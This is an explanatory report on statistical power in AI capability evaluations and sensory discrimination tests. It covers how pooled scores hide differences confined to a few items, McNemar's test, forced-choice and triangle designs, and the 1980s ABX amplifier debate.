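# Statistical power of capability evaluations when real differences exist on only a small share of items

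## What a capability evaluation compares, and what statistical power means

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as answering exam questions, fixing a faulty program, or reading a text aloud in a voice that listeners mistake for a person's. Evaluators often use these tests to compare a new model with its predecessor, a cheap way of running a model with an expensive one, or a machine's output with a human's. The statistical power of a comparison is the probability that it detects a real difference. Power depends on the number of questions, the noise in the answers, and how many of the questions the two systems differ on.

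Suppose that a developer puts the same 1,000 questions to two versions of a language model. On 950 of them the versions are equally good. On the other 50, which all happen to need arithmetic with dates, the old version answers correctly 30% of the time and the new one 70%. That is a large improvement for anyone who works with dates, but over the whole set it comes to 2 points, or 20 questions in 1,000. Meanwhile the versions disagree on some of the other 950 as well, by luck. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, notes that a model can differ from itself between two runs by more than the gap that separates it from a rival. If luck alone makes the two versions disagree on a tenth of the 950, the net score moves by about ten questions in either direction for no reason. A standard test on the total then detects the improvement a little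 less than half the time. The same test on the 50 date questions alone would detect it about 98 times in 100. (These figures, like the other worked examples below that name no source, are illustrations calculated with textbook formulas.)

### Two designs

The developer's test is a *paired benchmark*, in which both systems answer the same items and an answer key or grading program scores each answer. An item is one question, task or pair of stimuli. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the comparison depends on the *discordant* items, which one system gets right and the other gets wrong. Items that both systems pass or both fail give no information about which system is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains in its audit of long-video question answering.

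In a *forced-choice test*, a human or machine judge examines the outputs and must pick one of a fixed set of answers on every trial, such as which output came from which system, or which output is better. A judge who cannot tell the difference still scores at the guessing rate, g. With two alternatives, g is 1/2. In the triangle test of food science, where the taster gets three samples, two of them alike, and looks for the odd one out, g is 1/3. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a study of the speech synthesiser Qwen3-TTS, listeners heard a real recording and a synthetic clip of the same text in random order and chose the one they thought was real, so a perfect imitation would fool them half the time. The clues they mentioned included background speakers and the beeps around air-traffic radio messages, which occurred only in the real recordings. A recording without such sounds presumably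 gave them fewer clues.

*The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) distinguishes two-alternative forced choice from the A–Not A design, which also permits two answers. In the A–Not A design, the judge gets one stimulus at a time and says "A" or "not A". The judge can favour one answer, and a judge who calls every text machine-written will catch all the machine-written ones. In a two-alternative forced choice, the judge knows that each pair contains one of each kind, which removes this bias, although the judge may still prefer the first or second position. Forced choice also needs slightly fewer participants for the same power.

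### The vocabulary, on a coin

A judge who guesses at random between two alternatives behaves like a fair coin, so we can introduce the terms with coin tosses. Somebody tosses a coin 100 times to test whether it is biased. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested, here that the coin is fair. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the measured rate of heads and the true rate. For a true rate p and n tosses, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 5 percentage points for a fair coin tossed 100 times.

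Before tossing, the experimenter decides to call the coin biased if it lands heads 61 or more times, or 39 or fewer. A fair coin would be called biased 3.5% of the time. This is the *false alarm rate*, α, or type 1 error rate. (With cutoffs of 60 and 40, it would be 5.7%, above the customary 5%.) Now suppose the coin actually has a 65% chance of heads. It would then land heads at least 61 times in 83% of experiments, which is the *power*. The other 17% is the *miss rate*, β, or type 2 error rate, so power equals 1 − β.

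| Tosses | Standard error (fair coin) | Heads needed to call the coin biased | False alarm rate | Power if heads come up 65% of the time | Power if heads come up 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 18 or more, 7 or fewer | 4.3% | about 30% | 6% |
| 100 | 5 points | 61 or more, 39 or fewer | 3.5% | 83% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 221 or more, 179 or fewer | 4.0% | over 99% | 48% |

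The 65% comes from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), which imagines people choosing between two dialogue systems and gives the same power figures as the table for 100 people and for 25. The last column, added for this report, matters more here. A judge who can tell the difference on one trial in ten, and guesses on the other nine, is right 55% of the time. A 100-trial test is very unlikely to detect that judge's ability. A test's power is defined only for a difference of a stated size.

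The table also shows that low power can make detected effects look larger than they are. With 25 tosses, the experimenter needs at least 18 heads, or 72%, to announce a bias towards heads. The true rate is 65%, so every correct detection exaggerates the bias. An appendix to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* calculates this exaggeration for a benchmark of 500 questions on which two models agree 90% of the time and really differ by 2 points. The power is about 0.25, and the differences that reach significance overstate the true one by a factor of 1.9 on average.

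Usually an evaluator knows n and wants to know what the test can find. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a design detects with the chosen power, and by a convention that Düvel and Kopiez trace to the statistician Jacob Cohen, researchers mostly choose α = 5% and β = 20%. The formula takes two steps. To count as significant, a measured difference must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the *true* difference is 1.96 standard errors, the measured one will fall short of that line in half of all experiments, so the power is only 50%. Reaching 80% takes a further 0.84 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect is thus 2.80 standard errors, and for a paired benchmark with right-or-wrong scoring this gives approximately

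$$\text{MDE} \approx 2.80\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{n}}$$

where $p_{\text{disc}}$ is the proportion of discordant items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* draws from this formula the moral that a minimum detectable effect belongs to a particular pair of systems, since two systems that rarely disagree need a smaller gap to be told apart on the same questions. In the developer's example about 12.4% of the items are discordant, which makes the minimum detectable effect 3.1 points. The real difference was 2.

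*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how many questions are needed to detect a given difference. On assumptions that Miller calls fictional but reasonable, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and the paper suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. This is sound advice for detecting a 3-point average difference, but the developer's evaluation also had 1,000 questions and was still more likely than not to miss a 40-point difference that existed on only a small share of them.

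Many gaps on real leaderboards fall between 1.96 and 2.80 standard errors. On the benchmark HellaSwag, Llama-3-8B and gemma-7B differ by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found this gap significant by one version of the standard test (p = 0.049) but not by another (p = 0.054). Here p is the probability of a gap at least that large between equally good models. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take roughly twice as many questions. On one public leaderboard, 11 of 40 model pairs also fell short of 80% power.

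All of this assumes that the standard error is right, and it may well not be. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Even at 40%, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would raise false alarms about 24% of the time. One safeguard, which that paper uses, is a null test, which measures how often the procedure finds a difference between two samples from the same model, where no true difference can exist.

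### The difference share

Miller splits a system's score on item i into a long-run average $x_i$, which the system would reach if the item were repeated endlessly, and a random part that changes from run to run. Two systems really differ on an item if their long-run averages on it are different. Such an item is a *difference item*, and an item on which the averages are equal is a *no-difference item*. The *difference share*, π, is the fraction of items that are difference items. In the developer's case, it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

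The developer cannot determine π by counting disagreements. There would be about 124 discordant items, of which 95 are due to chance. Only about 29 of the 50 difference items would be discordant, because on the rest both versions happen to succeed or both happen to fail. The old version would come out ahead on four or five of those 29.

So far π has been the share of *items* that show a difference, but it can also be a share of *trials*. For example, a fault in the software that serves a model might garble 5% of all answers at random. A single run would look much like the earlier example, with about 50 spoiled answers in 1,000. On a second run, the date questions would cause trouble again, but the random fault would affect a new set of about 50 questions, only two or three of which were also affected in the first run. Strictly speaking, such a fault makes every item a difference item with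 a very small difference. Selecting particular questions therefore can't concentrate the effect, and the evaluator can only collect more trials or find the cause.

The share π can also refer to judges instead of items. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to label articles as human-written or AI-generated, one article at a time. In the first batch, four annotators who seldom or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI-generated articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones, which is hardly better than guessing. Five who frequently used the models for writing caught 93% and mislabeled about 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles in the whole study. A panel with one such expert for every nine novices would average 56 or 57% accuracy,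 and an evaluator who saw only that average might conclude that the texts were nearly indistinguishable, even though a tenth of the panel could easily tell them apart.

Repeated trials per judge can separate these cases. *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains* reports a triangle test in which 65 judges each tried six times to pick out the odd wine. They succeeded in 42% of trials, against 33% expected by chance. If a few perfect tasters had produced that surplus while everyone else guessed, about 13% of the panel, or eight or nine people, would have scored six out of six. If all the judges had the same slight ability, probably no one would have. The individual scores roughly followed the pattern for equal ability, and the researchers concluded that the judges were about equally skilled. Six trials each is enough to rule out a mix of perfect tasters and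 guessers, but probably not enough to show moderate differences between judges.

Which judges can detect a difference can also depend on the items they see. One of the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study correctly identified at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as AI-generated, but then only 17% of those by o1-pro.

### How large, or whether at all

An evaluator who wants to know the average difference over a population of tasks has to state the population, because the answer depends on it. The developer's improvement raises the average score by 2 points on a question set in which 5% of the questions involve dates, and by 8 points on the questions of customers who ask about dates a fifth of the time. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set, and the standard error measures how far the sample average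 is likely to be from the average over that set. Kotawala observes that without some such assumption, the gap on these exact questions is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. Card and colleagues distinguish a broader claim, about the training *method* rather than the trained model, and testing that claim would also require accounting for variation between training runs.

For this question, the items with no difference belong in the average because they are part of the population. If most tasks are unaffected, a small average difference is the correct answer.

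Other evaluators want to know whether any difference exists. A company that compresses a model to save money may have promised its customers that nothing has changed, and that promise would be broken if the compressed model failed on even one kind of task, however rare. The triangle test addresses this sort of question. According to its international standard (ISO, 2021), it determines neither the size nor the direction of a difference. These evaluators may search for a difference wherever they like, and a representative sample is often a poor place to look. However, they cannot infer from hand-picked items alone how much ordinary users would notice.

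A null result can mislead them too. Dellapina, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Flavonoid-Rich Extracts from Lemon and Orange By-Products*, gave 23 tasters cookies with and without capsules of citrus extract, found no significant difference and concluded that the capsules hid the bitter taste. They may be right, but if one taster in five could really tell the cookies apart, a triangle test with 23 answers would fail to detect the difference about six times in ten.

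The two questions have different null hypotheses, so they can have different correct answers for the same pair of systems. Suppose a new version is better on 25 questions and worse by the same amount on 25 others. The average difference is zero, so there is no effect for a paired test of the average to detect, even with a million questions of the same mix. A judge asked which output is *better* will also split evenly between the versions. A judge asked only which version produced each output can learn to recognise both the gains and the losses, and for that judge the difference share is still 5%.

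## How the share of real differences sets the power of a forced-choice test

The coin that came up heads 55% of the time represents a judge who can tell two outputs apart on one trial in ten and guesses on the other nine. We can use the same arithmetic for any difference share and any level of skill to calculate how many trials a forced-choice test needs.

### From the difference share to the number of trials

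Suppose listeners hear 100 pairs of clips, each a real recording and a synthetic copy, and only 20 of the pairs contain a clue to which clip is synthetic. On those 20, the listeners pick the real recording 80% of the time and get 16 right. On the other 80, they can only guess and get about 40 right, for a total of about 56 out of 100.

In general, the judge succeeds at the rate $p_1$ on a share π of the trials and at the guessing rate g on the rest, so the overall probability of a correct answer is

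$$p_c = \pi p_1 + (1-\pi)g = g + \pi(p_1 - g)$$

In the right-hand form, $p_1 - g$ is the judge's advantage over guessing on trials with a real difference, here 30 points. Multiplying it by π, the share of such trials, gives the judge's advantage across all trials. If a fifth of the trials contain a real difference, the 30-point advantage shrinks to 6 points.

Listeners who average 56% beat chance by 6 points, a fifth of the margin they would have if every pair had a giveaway. But their scores are about as noisy as a pure guesser's. Over 100 trials, the standard error is 4.96 points for these listeners and 5 points for the guesser.

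The number of trials follows from the same two steps as the minimum detectable effect, except that only a score *above* guessing now counts as evidence. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the cutoff score therefore lies 1.645 standard errors above g instead of 1.96, and for 80% power it lies 0.84 standard errors below $p_c$. The gap between g and $p_c$ has to hold both distances, and solving for n gives

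$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{g(1-g)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}}{p_c - g}\right)^2$$

*Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) gives the same formula for any false alarm rate and power. sensR is a software package for analysing taste tests and similar experiments.

The table applies the formula to two-alternative tests with judges who are right on 80% of difference items. The last column gives the power of a fixed 100-trial test that requires at least 59 correct answers.

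| Difference share π | Expected score | Trials needed for 80% power | Trials among them with a real difference | Power with 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15 | 15 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 67 | about 33 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 428 | about 86 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1,716 | about 172 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 51.5% | 6,868 | about 343 | 8% |

Each time π halves, the number of trials roughly quadruples. When $p_c$ is close to g, the two square roots in the formula are nearly equal, and it simplifies to

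$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\, g(1-g)}{\pi^2 (p_1-g)^2}$$

For the judges in the table, the number of trials needed is about $17.2/\pi^2$. Halving the judge's advantage, $p_1 - g$, quadruples that number, just as halving $\pi$ does. Better judges need fewer trials, but even one who never missed a real difference would need about 617 at $\pi = 0.1$.

I expect most people would get the fourth column wrong. At π = 0.1, the test needs about 172 trials with real differences to outweigh the luck on the 1,544 trials without one. Running 150 trials to get 15 real differences would not be enough, even though 15 trials are enough when every trial has a difference. Those 15 would add only 4 or 5 correct answers to what guessing would give, while luck on the other 135 moves the score by about 6 in either direction.

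These numbers approximate whole numbers of correct answers with a smooth curve, which overstates the power of small tests. An exact calculation gives the 15-trial test 65% power. Sixteen trials give just under 80%, seventeen give 76%, and eighteen give 87%. Power drops at seventeen because the required score rises from 12 to 13, which lowers the false alarm rate but makes the test harder to pass. Christensen gives a larger example, a triangle test with a target of 80% power, where 297 trials are enough but 300 "just to be on the safe side" give only 77%. Since software can do the exact calculation at once, Christensen sees no reason to use the approximation for planning, but it is still the easiest way to see how n depends on π.

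Counting only high scores as evidence of discrimination also carries a small risk. A listener might hear a difference on every pair but consistently mistake the synthetic clip for the real one, perhaps because it has less hiss. That listener would score well below 50%, and a one-sided test would miss their ability to tell the clips apart.

### Discriminators and guessers

Food scientists have used a version of the mixture formula for decades, with the shares referring to tasters instead of items. In their *guessing model*, a proportion $p_d$ of the tasters are "discriminators", who always perceive the difference and answer correctly, and everyone else guesses. This is the formula above with $p_1 = 1$:

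$$p_c = g + p_d(1-g)$$

With two alternatives, the expected score is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 p_d$, and in a triangle test it is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 p_d$. If a fifth of the tasters are discriminators, the group's expected score is 60% in the first case and 47% in the second. Analysts also solve for $p_d = (p_c - g)/(1-g)$ to remove lucky guesses from a score. A two-alternative score of 60% gives an estimated 20% discriminators.

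Christensen works through a small test with 20 tasters and a guessing rate of one half. On average, half of the tasters are discriminators, who can always taste the difference, so the expected score is 75%. The test requires 15 correct answers to detect a difference, and its power is only 62%.

Under this model, the triangle test appears more efficient than the two-alternative test, because guessers are right less often when choosing among three samples. To detect a panel in which one fifth are discriminators, the approximate formula gives 81 trials for the triangle test and 153 for the two-alternative test. As $p_d$ approaches zero, the ratio of the first number to the second approaches one half.

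The problem is the assumption that people either always taste a difference or never do. Christensen calls it "almost always" unreasonable and suggests that the ability to discriminate varies across the panel. If we instead read $p_d$ as the *probability* that a taster discriminates on a given trial, most of the arithmetic still holds, but the power calculation may not. When tasters differ and each does several trials, one taster's answers tend to be correlated, so the number of trials overstates the evidence.

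In an extreme case, one person in ten is a perfect taster and the rest guess. A hundred people who each do one trial will include about ten perfect tasters. Ten people who each do ten trials will include none about 35% of the time, in which case the test can give a positive result only by chance. Likewise, if only a tenth of all text passages contain a difference, ten passages judged by ten people each are a much riskier sample than a hundred passages judged once each.

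### A distance in place of a proportion

The main alternative to the guessing model comes from papers the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. A *Thurstonian* model assumes that a lemonade tastes slightly different to the same person each time, because of noise in the senses and in the sample, and it doesn't divide people into discriminators and guessers. Repeated tastings of one lemonade therefore produce a bell curve of perceived sweetness, and a sweeter lemonade produces the same curve further to the right. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations of the curve, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). At d′ = 0 the lemonades are indistinguishable, and at d′ = 1 the curves overlap a lot but the sweeter lemonade usually tastes sweeter.

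A taster asked which of two samples is sweeter picks the one that seems sweeter at that moment. The difference between the two perceptions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of a correct answer is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 76% when d′ = 1.

A triangle test is harder because the taster doesn't know what the difference is and has to look for the sample that is furthest from the other two. Suppose a taster perceives sweetness levels of 4 and 7 in two glasses of the ordinary lemonade, and 8 in a glass of the sweeter one. If asked to name the sweetest glass, the taster correctly picks the 8, but if asked to name the odd one out, the same taster wrongly picks the 4, because 7 and 8 are closer together.

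*Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2024) gives success rates for several protocols at a d′ of almost exactly 1. The table adjusts these rates to d′ = 1 and adds two calculated columns: the share of discriminators estimated with the guessing model, and the number of trials needed for 80% power. AFC stands for "alternative forced choice".

| Protocol | What the judge does | Guessing rate | Correct at d′ = 1 | Inferred discriminators | Trials needed |
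|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | picks the stronger of two | 1/2 | 76% | 52% | 21 |
| 3-AFC | picks the strongest of three | 1/3 | 63% | 45% | 16 |
| Tetrad | sorts four samples into two pairs | 1/3 | 49% | 24% | 56 |
| Triangle | finds the odd one of three | 1/3 | 42% | 13% | about 200 |
| Duo-trio | finds which of two matches a reference | 1/2 | 58% | 16% | about 225 |

The triangle test needs about half as many trials as a two-alternative test when the proportion of discriminators is held fixed, but more than nine times as many as the 2-AFC when the perceptual distance is held fixed. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because fixing one quantity does not fix the other across tests. The guessing model assumes that $p_d$ depends only on the tasters and the lemonade, so it would stay the same if the experimenter changed the question. Under the Thurstonian model, switching from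 the 2-AFC question to the triangle question is enough to lower $p_d$ from 52% to 13%.

Experiments can show which quantity is more stable. In *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, Frijters (1980) had 18 people sniff paper strips dipped in different concentrations of a scented chemical. Each trial had three strips, and the same people did the task under three instructions: find the odd one, find the strongest, or find the weakest. Averaged over the six comparisons, they found the odd strip 47% of the time and the strongest or weakest 65% of the time. Under the guessing model, these scores imply that a fifth of the judgements came from real discrimination in the odd-strip task and nearly half in the other two, although the people and the smells were the same.

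The discrepancy mostly disappears when results are expressed as d′. For a tenfold rise in concentration, d′ increased by 3.90 under the odd-one-out instruction and by an average of 3.56 under the other two, a difference well within chance. The experiment was small, though, so there could still be a true gap of a quarter or so. Everyone did the odd-one-out task first, so practice might have helped them with the later instructions. But practice would have raised d′ in the later tasks, and it was slightly lower.

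Research on drinking water supports the same conclusion. In earlier work, people were more consistent in saying whether they preferred tap or distilled water than in picking the odd one out. *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity only if the task can* repeated the comparison and added conditions in which the preference task had the same decision structure as the odd-one-out task. In those conditions, the advantage of preference disappeared. A single model with the same d′ for everyone and a quarter of people preferring distilled water fitted all the data very well.

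Worch and Delcher (2013), in *A Practical Guideline for Discrimination Testing Combining both the Proportion of Discriminators*, recommend using the guessing model and the d′ model together, since both start from the same score. They grant that the guessing model is tied to one method at a time and can't explain why the same tasters do better under one instruction than another, but they point out that d′, a signal-to-noise ratio, is hard to explain to people who have to make decisions about food. Using both seems fine for reporting a result, but the evidence favours d′ for choosing a protocol.

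The gap between protocols also widens as differences get subtler. When d′ is small, the advantage over guessing is proportional to d′ in the 2-AFC, but to d′ squared in the triangle and the duo-trio. Reducing d′ from 1 to 0.5 raises the number of trials needed from 21 to 79 in the 2-AFC, and from 225 to about 3,100 in the duo-trio.

The 1/π² law still holds, because d′ and π describe separate things. The perceptual distance d′ on an item where the systems differ determines $p_1$, the probability of a correct answer on that item. A smaller share π of such items then brings the overall proportion of correct answers closer to chance. If a tenth of the items have d′ = 1 and the rest have d′ = 0, a 2-AFC needs about 2,300 trials and a triangle test about 19,000. An analyst who fitted a single d′ to all the two-alternative answers would get about 0.09, which would suggest a barely perceptible difference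 on every item. With one trial per item, the analyst cannot tell from the score alone whether the difference is tiny on every item or larger on a tenth of them.

Switching to the 2-AFC isn't always possible, though, because the judge has to know what to look for. If one synthetic clip lacks background noise, another stresses the wrong word and a third has an odd breath, there may be no single attribute to name. The triangle test doesn't require the experimenter to specify one, which Frijters lists as an advantage. Asking "Which is the real recording?" partly solves the problem if the listeners have a decent idea of what real recordings sound like.

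### The ABX dispute

In the 1980s, hi-fi enthusiasts argued heatedly about most of these issues because of a device called the ABX comparator. As Burstein (1990) describes it in *By the Numbers*, the machine randomly sets X to be one of two components, A or B. The listener can switch freely among all three before deciding which one X is. This is repeated, typically for 16 trials, with X set at random each time. A listener who guesses is right half the time on average.

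In April 1985 the magazine *Audio* reported such a test of two expensive amplifiers, a McIntosh and apparently a Levinson. The listener, Greenhill, identified X correctly in 10 of 16 trials. He and David Clark, who co-invented the ABX box, had required 12 correct answers. They reported no significant difference in sound and took this to confirm Clark's belief that "well-designed amplifiers today differ little sonically."

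Les Leventhal, a psychologist at the University of Manitoba, objected to the inference. Leventhal (1985), in *How Conventional Statistical Analyses Can Prevent Finding Audible Differences in Listening Tests*, included a table of error rates for tests of different lengths, and the hi-fi magazine Stereophile printed an excerpt the following year. These are the rows that keep the false alarm rate below 5%:

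| Trials | Correct answers required | False alarm rate | Miss rate if the listener is right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 3.8% | 83% | 55% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.3% | 66% | 14% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 59 | 4.4% | 38% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If a listener can identify the amplifier 60% of the time, a 16-trial test will miss the difference five times in six, and even a 100-trial test will miss it more than a third of the time. Leventhal concluded in Stereophile that it was unsurprising that 16-trial tests failed to find subtle differences. More trials or a lower pass mark would make misses less likely, but a lower pass mark would also cause more false alarms.

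Clark replied that a listener might make over a thousand comparisons before making those 16 decisions. Leventhal answered in Stereophile that Clark's own statistics counted the decisions, and I think that's right. Switching back and forth a hundred times before answering may well raise the chance that the answer is correct, and $p_1$ should include that effect, but the test still has only 16 answers.

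Leventhal's full table also helps interpret the McIntosh test, because it gives the chance of scoring 10 or fewer out of 16. If Greenhill's true rate of correct answers had been 90%, that chance would have been about 0.3%. It would have been 8% at a true rate of 80%, a third at 70%, and two-thirds at 60%. The test is therefore good evidence against an obvious difference between the amplifiers, but almost no evidence against a subtle one.

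Thomas Nousaine, a reader from Chicago, thought the subtle case was irrelevant. In his letter, printed with Stereophile's *The Double-Blind Debate #2*, he first distinguishes validity from reliability. A well-designed experiment measures the right thing even with a single trial, and more trials only make us surer of the answer. So the way to detect a subtle difference is to design a sensitive test. Reviewers in the hi-fi magazines seemed to hear differences easily, and Clark and Greenhill had auditioned the equipment beforehand, on their own systems and with familiar music, so Nousaine found it hard to believe that such a procedure could have a sensitivity below 0.9.

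This is a fair answer to reviewers who call the differences obvious, but it is a weak estimate of what listeners can do blind because, as Nousaine himself remarked in Stereophile, differences heard in open sessions sometimes "mystically disappear under blind conditions." In Stereophile's *The Double-Blind Debate #1* (1986), David Carlstrom of the ABX Company described hearing clear differences in test after test, confidently naming each amplifier, and being wrong as often as right. We can therefore infer very little about $p_1$ from a listener's confidence in an open audition.

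Nousaine read a value of 0.6 in Leventhal's table as a difference present on 60% of the trials, so that "for every 10 trials only 6 real trials occur" and a 16-trial test is really a 10-trial test. He recommended choosing programme material (the recordings played during the test) on which the difference is *always* present, so that one could test for differences that occur only 10% or even 1% of the time.

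Leventhal had defined the number differently, as the proportion of correct identifications that the listener would make in an endless series of trials. Guessing alone gives half of those. If a listener is right 60% of the time and never misses a real difference, the difference is present on only 20% of the trials, by the correction for guessing. A difference present on 60% of the trials would produce a score of 80%, and there the 16-trial test misses only one time in five. So Nousaine's reading made Leventhal's hard case look much easier than it was. (If the listener sometimes misses real differences, the share behind a 60% score is higher. At $p_1 = 0.8$ it is a third.)

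The "10-trial test" description has another flaw, because the empty trials still count towards the score, raising the pass mark and adding noise. If Nousaine's 60% is right, consider a listener who detects every real difference. In a 10-trial test where the difference is always present, this listener gets all ten right and always passes, since the pass mark is nine. In a 16-trial test with ten real trials and six empty ones, the pass mark is 12, so the listener must also guess at least two of the six empty trials correctly, which happens 89% of the time.

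The test has much less power with the corrected share. Of its 16 trials, about three then contain a real difference and the other thirteen are guesses. The listener needs nine of the thirteen guesses to be right, which happens 13% of the time. (Leventhal's figure is 17%, because the number of real trials can vary.) Adding enough trials to make up for the missing real ones, as Nousaine's reasoning suggests, would not be enough. For a listener with $p_1 = 0.8$ and a difference on 60% of the trials, his rule gives 15/0.6, or 25 trials. The correct number is 46, and the shortfall grows as the share falls.

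Even so, the case for Nousaine's practical advice is stronger than he made it. A perfect listener scores 60% when a fifth of the recordings reveal the difference. On a random mix of recordings, the test needs about 150 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting that ability. If the tester plays only the revealing recordings, five trials are enough, because a guesser gets all five right only 3% of the time. The number of trials needed grows with 1/π², so leaving out the other recordings reduces it by far more than Nousaine's arithmetic implied. Finding revealing recordings without fooling oneself is a separate problem.

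Nousaine mentioned using a group when no good selection is available, for example ten listeners with 16 trials each. Those 160 trials would have about 81% power even in Leventhal's 60% case, as long as the listeners are about equally good.

A 60% score can also come from a listener who faintly hears the difference on every recording. If the listener picks whichever of A and B seems closer to X, much as in a duo-trio test, that score corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. For that listener π is already 1, so there is no better material of the same kind to choose. Leventhal's table applies equally to both listeners, but Nousaine's remedy helps only the one who hears the difference on some of the recordings. The listener who hears it faintly on all of them still needs about 150 ABX trials, or loudspeakers that make the difference easier to hear.

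## How pooled scores hide a difference confined to few items

Most benchmarks check answers against a key, but many of their questions may still give no evidence about which of two models is better, because both models always pass, both always fail, or they differ only by luck. If two models each solve a problem in 80% of attempts and each tries it once, one will pass and the other will fail 32% of the time, purely by chance.

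A question that each model passes 80% of the time adds noise to the pooled score, which can hide a real difference elsewhere in the set, whereas one that both models always pass only makes the evaluation take longer to run.

### How often a question separates two models

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, reports how twelve models answered all 406 questions in a benchmark on Indian financial regulation. There were 143 questions that every model got right and 5 that every model got wrong, so 148 questions, or 36%, did not distinguish between any two models.

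A question that k of the twelve models answer correctly separates k(12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs, which is 11 pairs when one model fails and 36 when six do. The 134 questions that between four and nine models got right made up a third of the benchmark but accounted for 68.9% of all separations.

Some questions probably separated the twelve models by how they formatted their answers rather than by a real difference in capability. A strict string-matching program marked the answers in Pall's main results. A small language model later re-marked three of the four question types and accepted 93 of the lowest-scoring model's 99 answers that the program had rejected, though the small model makes mistakes too.

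Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, report an even larger share of such cases in pairwise judging, where a language model reads two answers to the same question and picks the one that seems more likely to be correct. Across five benchmarks, almost 60% of the pairs contained two correct answers or two wrong ones. (The paper's range for individual benchmarks implies somewhat more, between 63% and 74%.)

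The judge still had to choose, and its choices on these pairs were not random. A ranking of the models based only on these pairs still resembled their ranking by accuracy, though less closely than a ranking based on all pairs. One cause was that some models, usually the less accurate ones, kept repeating themselves after answering. When Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one answer in such a pair, the judge's rate of picking it fell from 65% to 29%. The same change had no clear effect when one answer was right and the other wrong. So two answers can be equally correct and still differ in a way that affects a judge's choice. Whether such a pair is a no-difference item depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

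Whether a question separates models also depends on which models are compared. Even a question that splits Pall's twelve models six against six, the most even split possible, leaves 30 of the 66 pairs unseparated. A question that only one model fails is useless for comparing the other eleven, but it may help an evaluator find that model's weakness. The 143 questions that all twelve models passed might well separate one of them from a badly compressed copy of itself.

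The number of benchmark questions that help distinguish two models depends on which models are compared. Kotawala published data on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b, which give nearly identical answers, had only 52 discordant questions, meaning questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B, which both scored about 61%, had 2,888.

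### McNemar's test

The usual test for paired right-or-wrong scores, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant items. Let b be the number of items that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally good on average, each discordant item is like the toss of a fair coin. The difference b − c should then be near zero, and luck will typically move it by about $\sqrt{b+c}$ in either direction. The test statistic is

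$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is small, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

In the HellaSwag comparison of gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249. This gives z = 46/√544, or 1.97, which is barely significant. The other 9,498 questions don't enter the calculation. Deleting them would increase the gap between the models from 0.46 to 8.5 percentage points, but z would still be 1.97.

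Items that both models always pass or always fail shrink the average difference without reducing the power of McNemar's test. Chance disagreements on the other items with no real difference do reduce it. In the developer's comparison from the first section, the new version is much better on 50 date questions out of 1,000. On average, the new version alone is right on 72 questions and the old version alone on 52, so z is about 1.8. The date questions account for the whole gap of 20 but only 29 of the 124 disagreements. If the two versions never disagreed by chance on the other 950 questions, z would be about 3.7.

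### The sample size for a rare difference

To plan a comparison, we need the variance of the paired difference. Let D be +1 on an item that only the new system passes, −1 on an item that only the old one passes, and 0 otherwise. The square of D is 1 on every discordant item and 0 on the rest, so the average of D² is simply the proportion of discordant items. The variance is this proportion minus the square of the average difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes it as

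$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = q_A + q_B - (q_A - q_B)^2$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of questions that only model A or only model B gets right. Wang also shows that a test based on this variance gives nearly the same answer as the coin-toss test, and as the bootstrap, which estimates the noise by redrawing the questions at random many times.

Now suppose that a share π of the items are difference items. On these, the new system is better by δ on average, and a proportion d of them are discordant. On the no-difference items, the systems disagree by luck at a rate η. The average difference over the whole set is then πδ, because luck favours neither system, and the variance is

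$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \pi d + (1-\pi)\eta - (\pi\delta)^2$$

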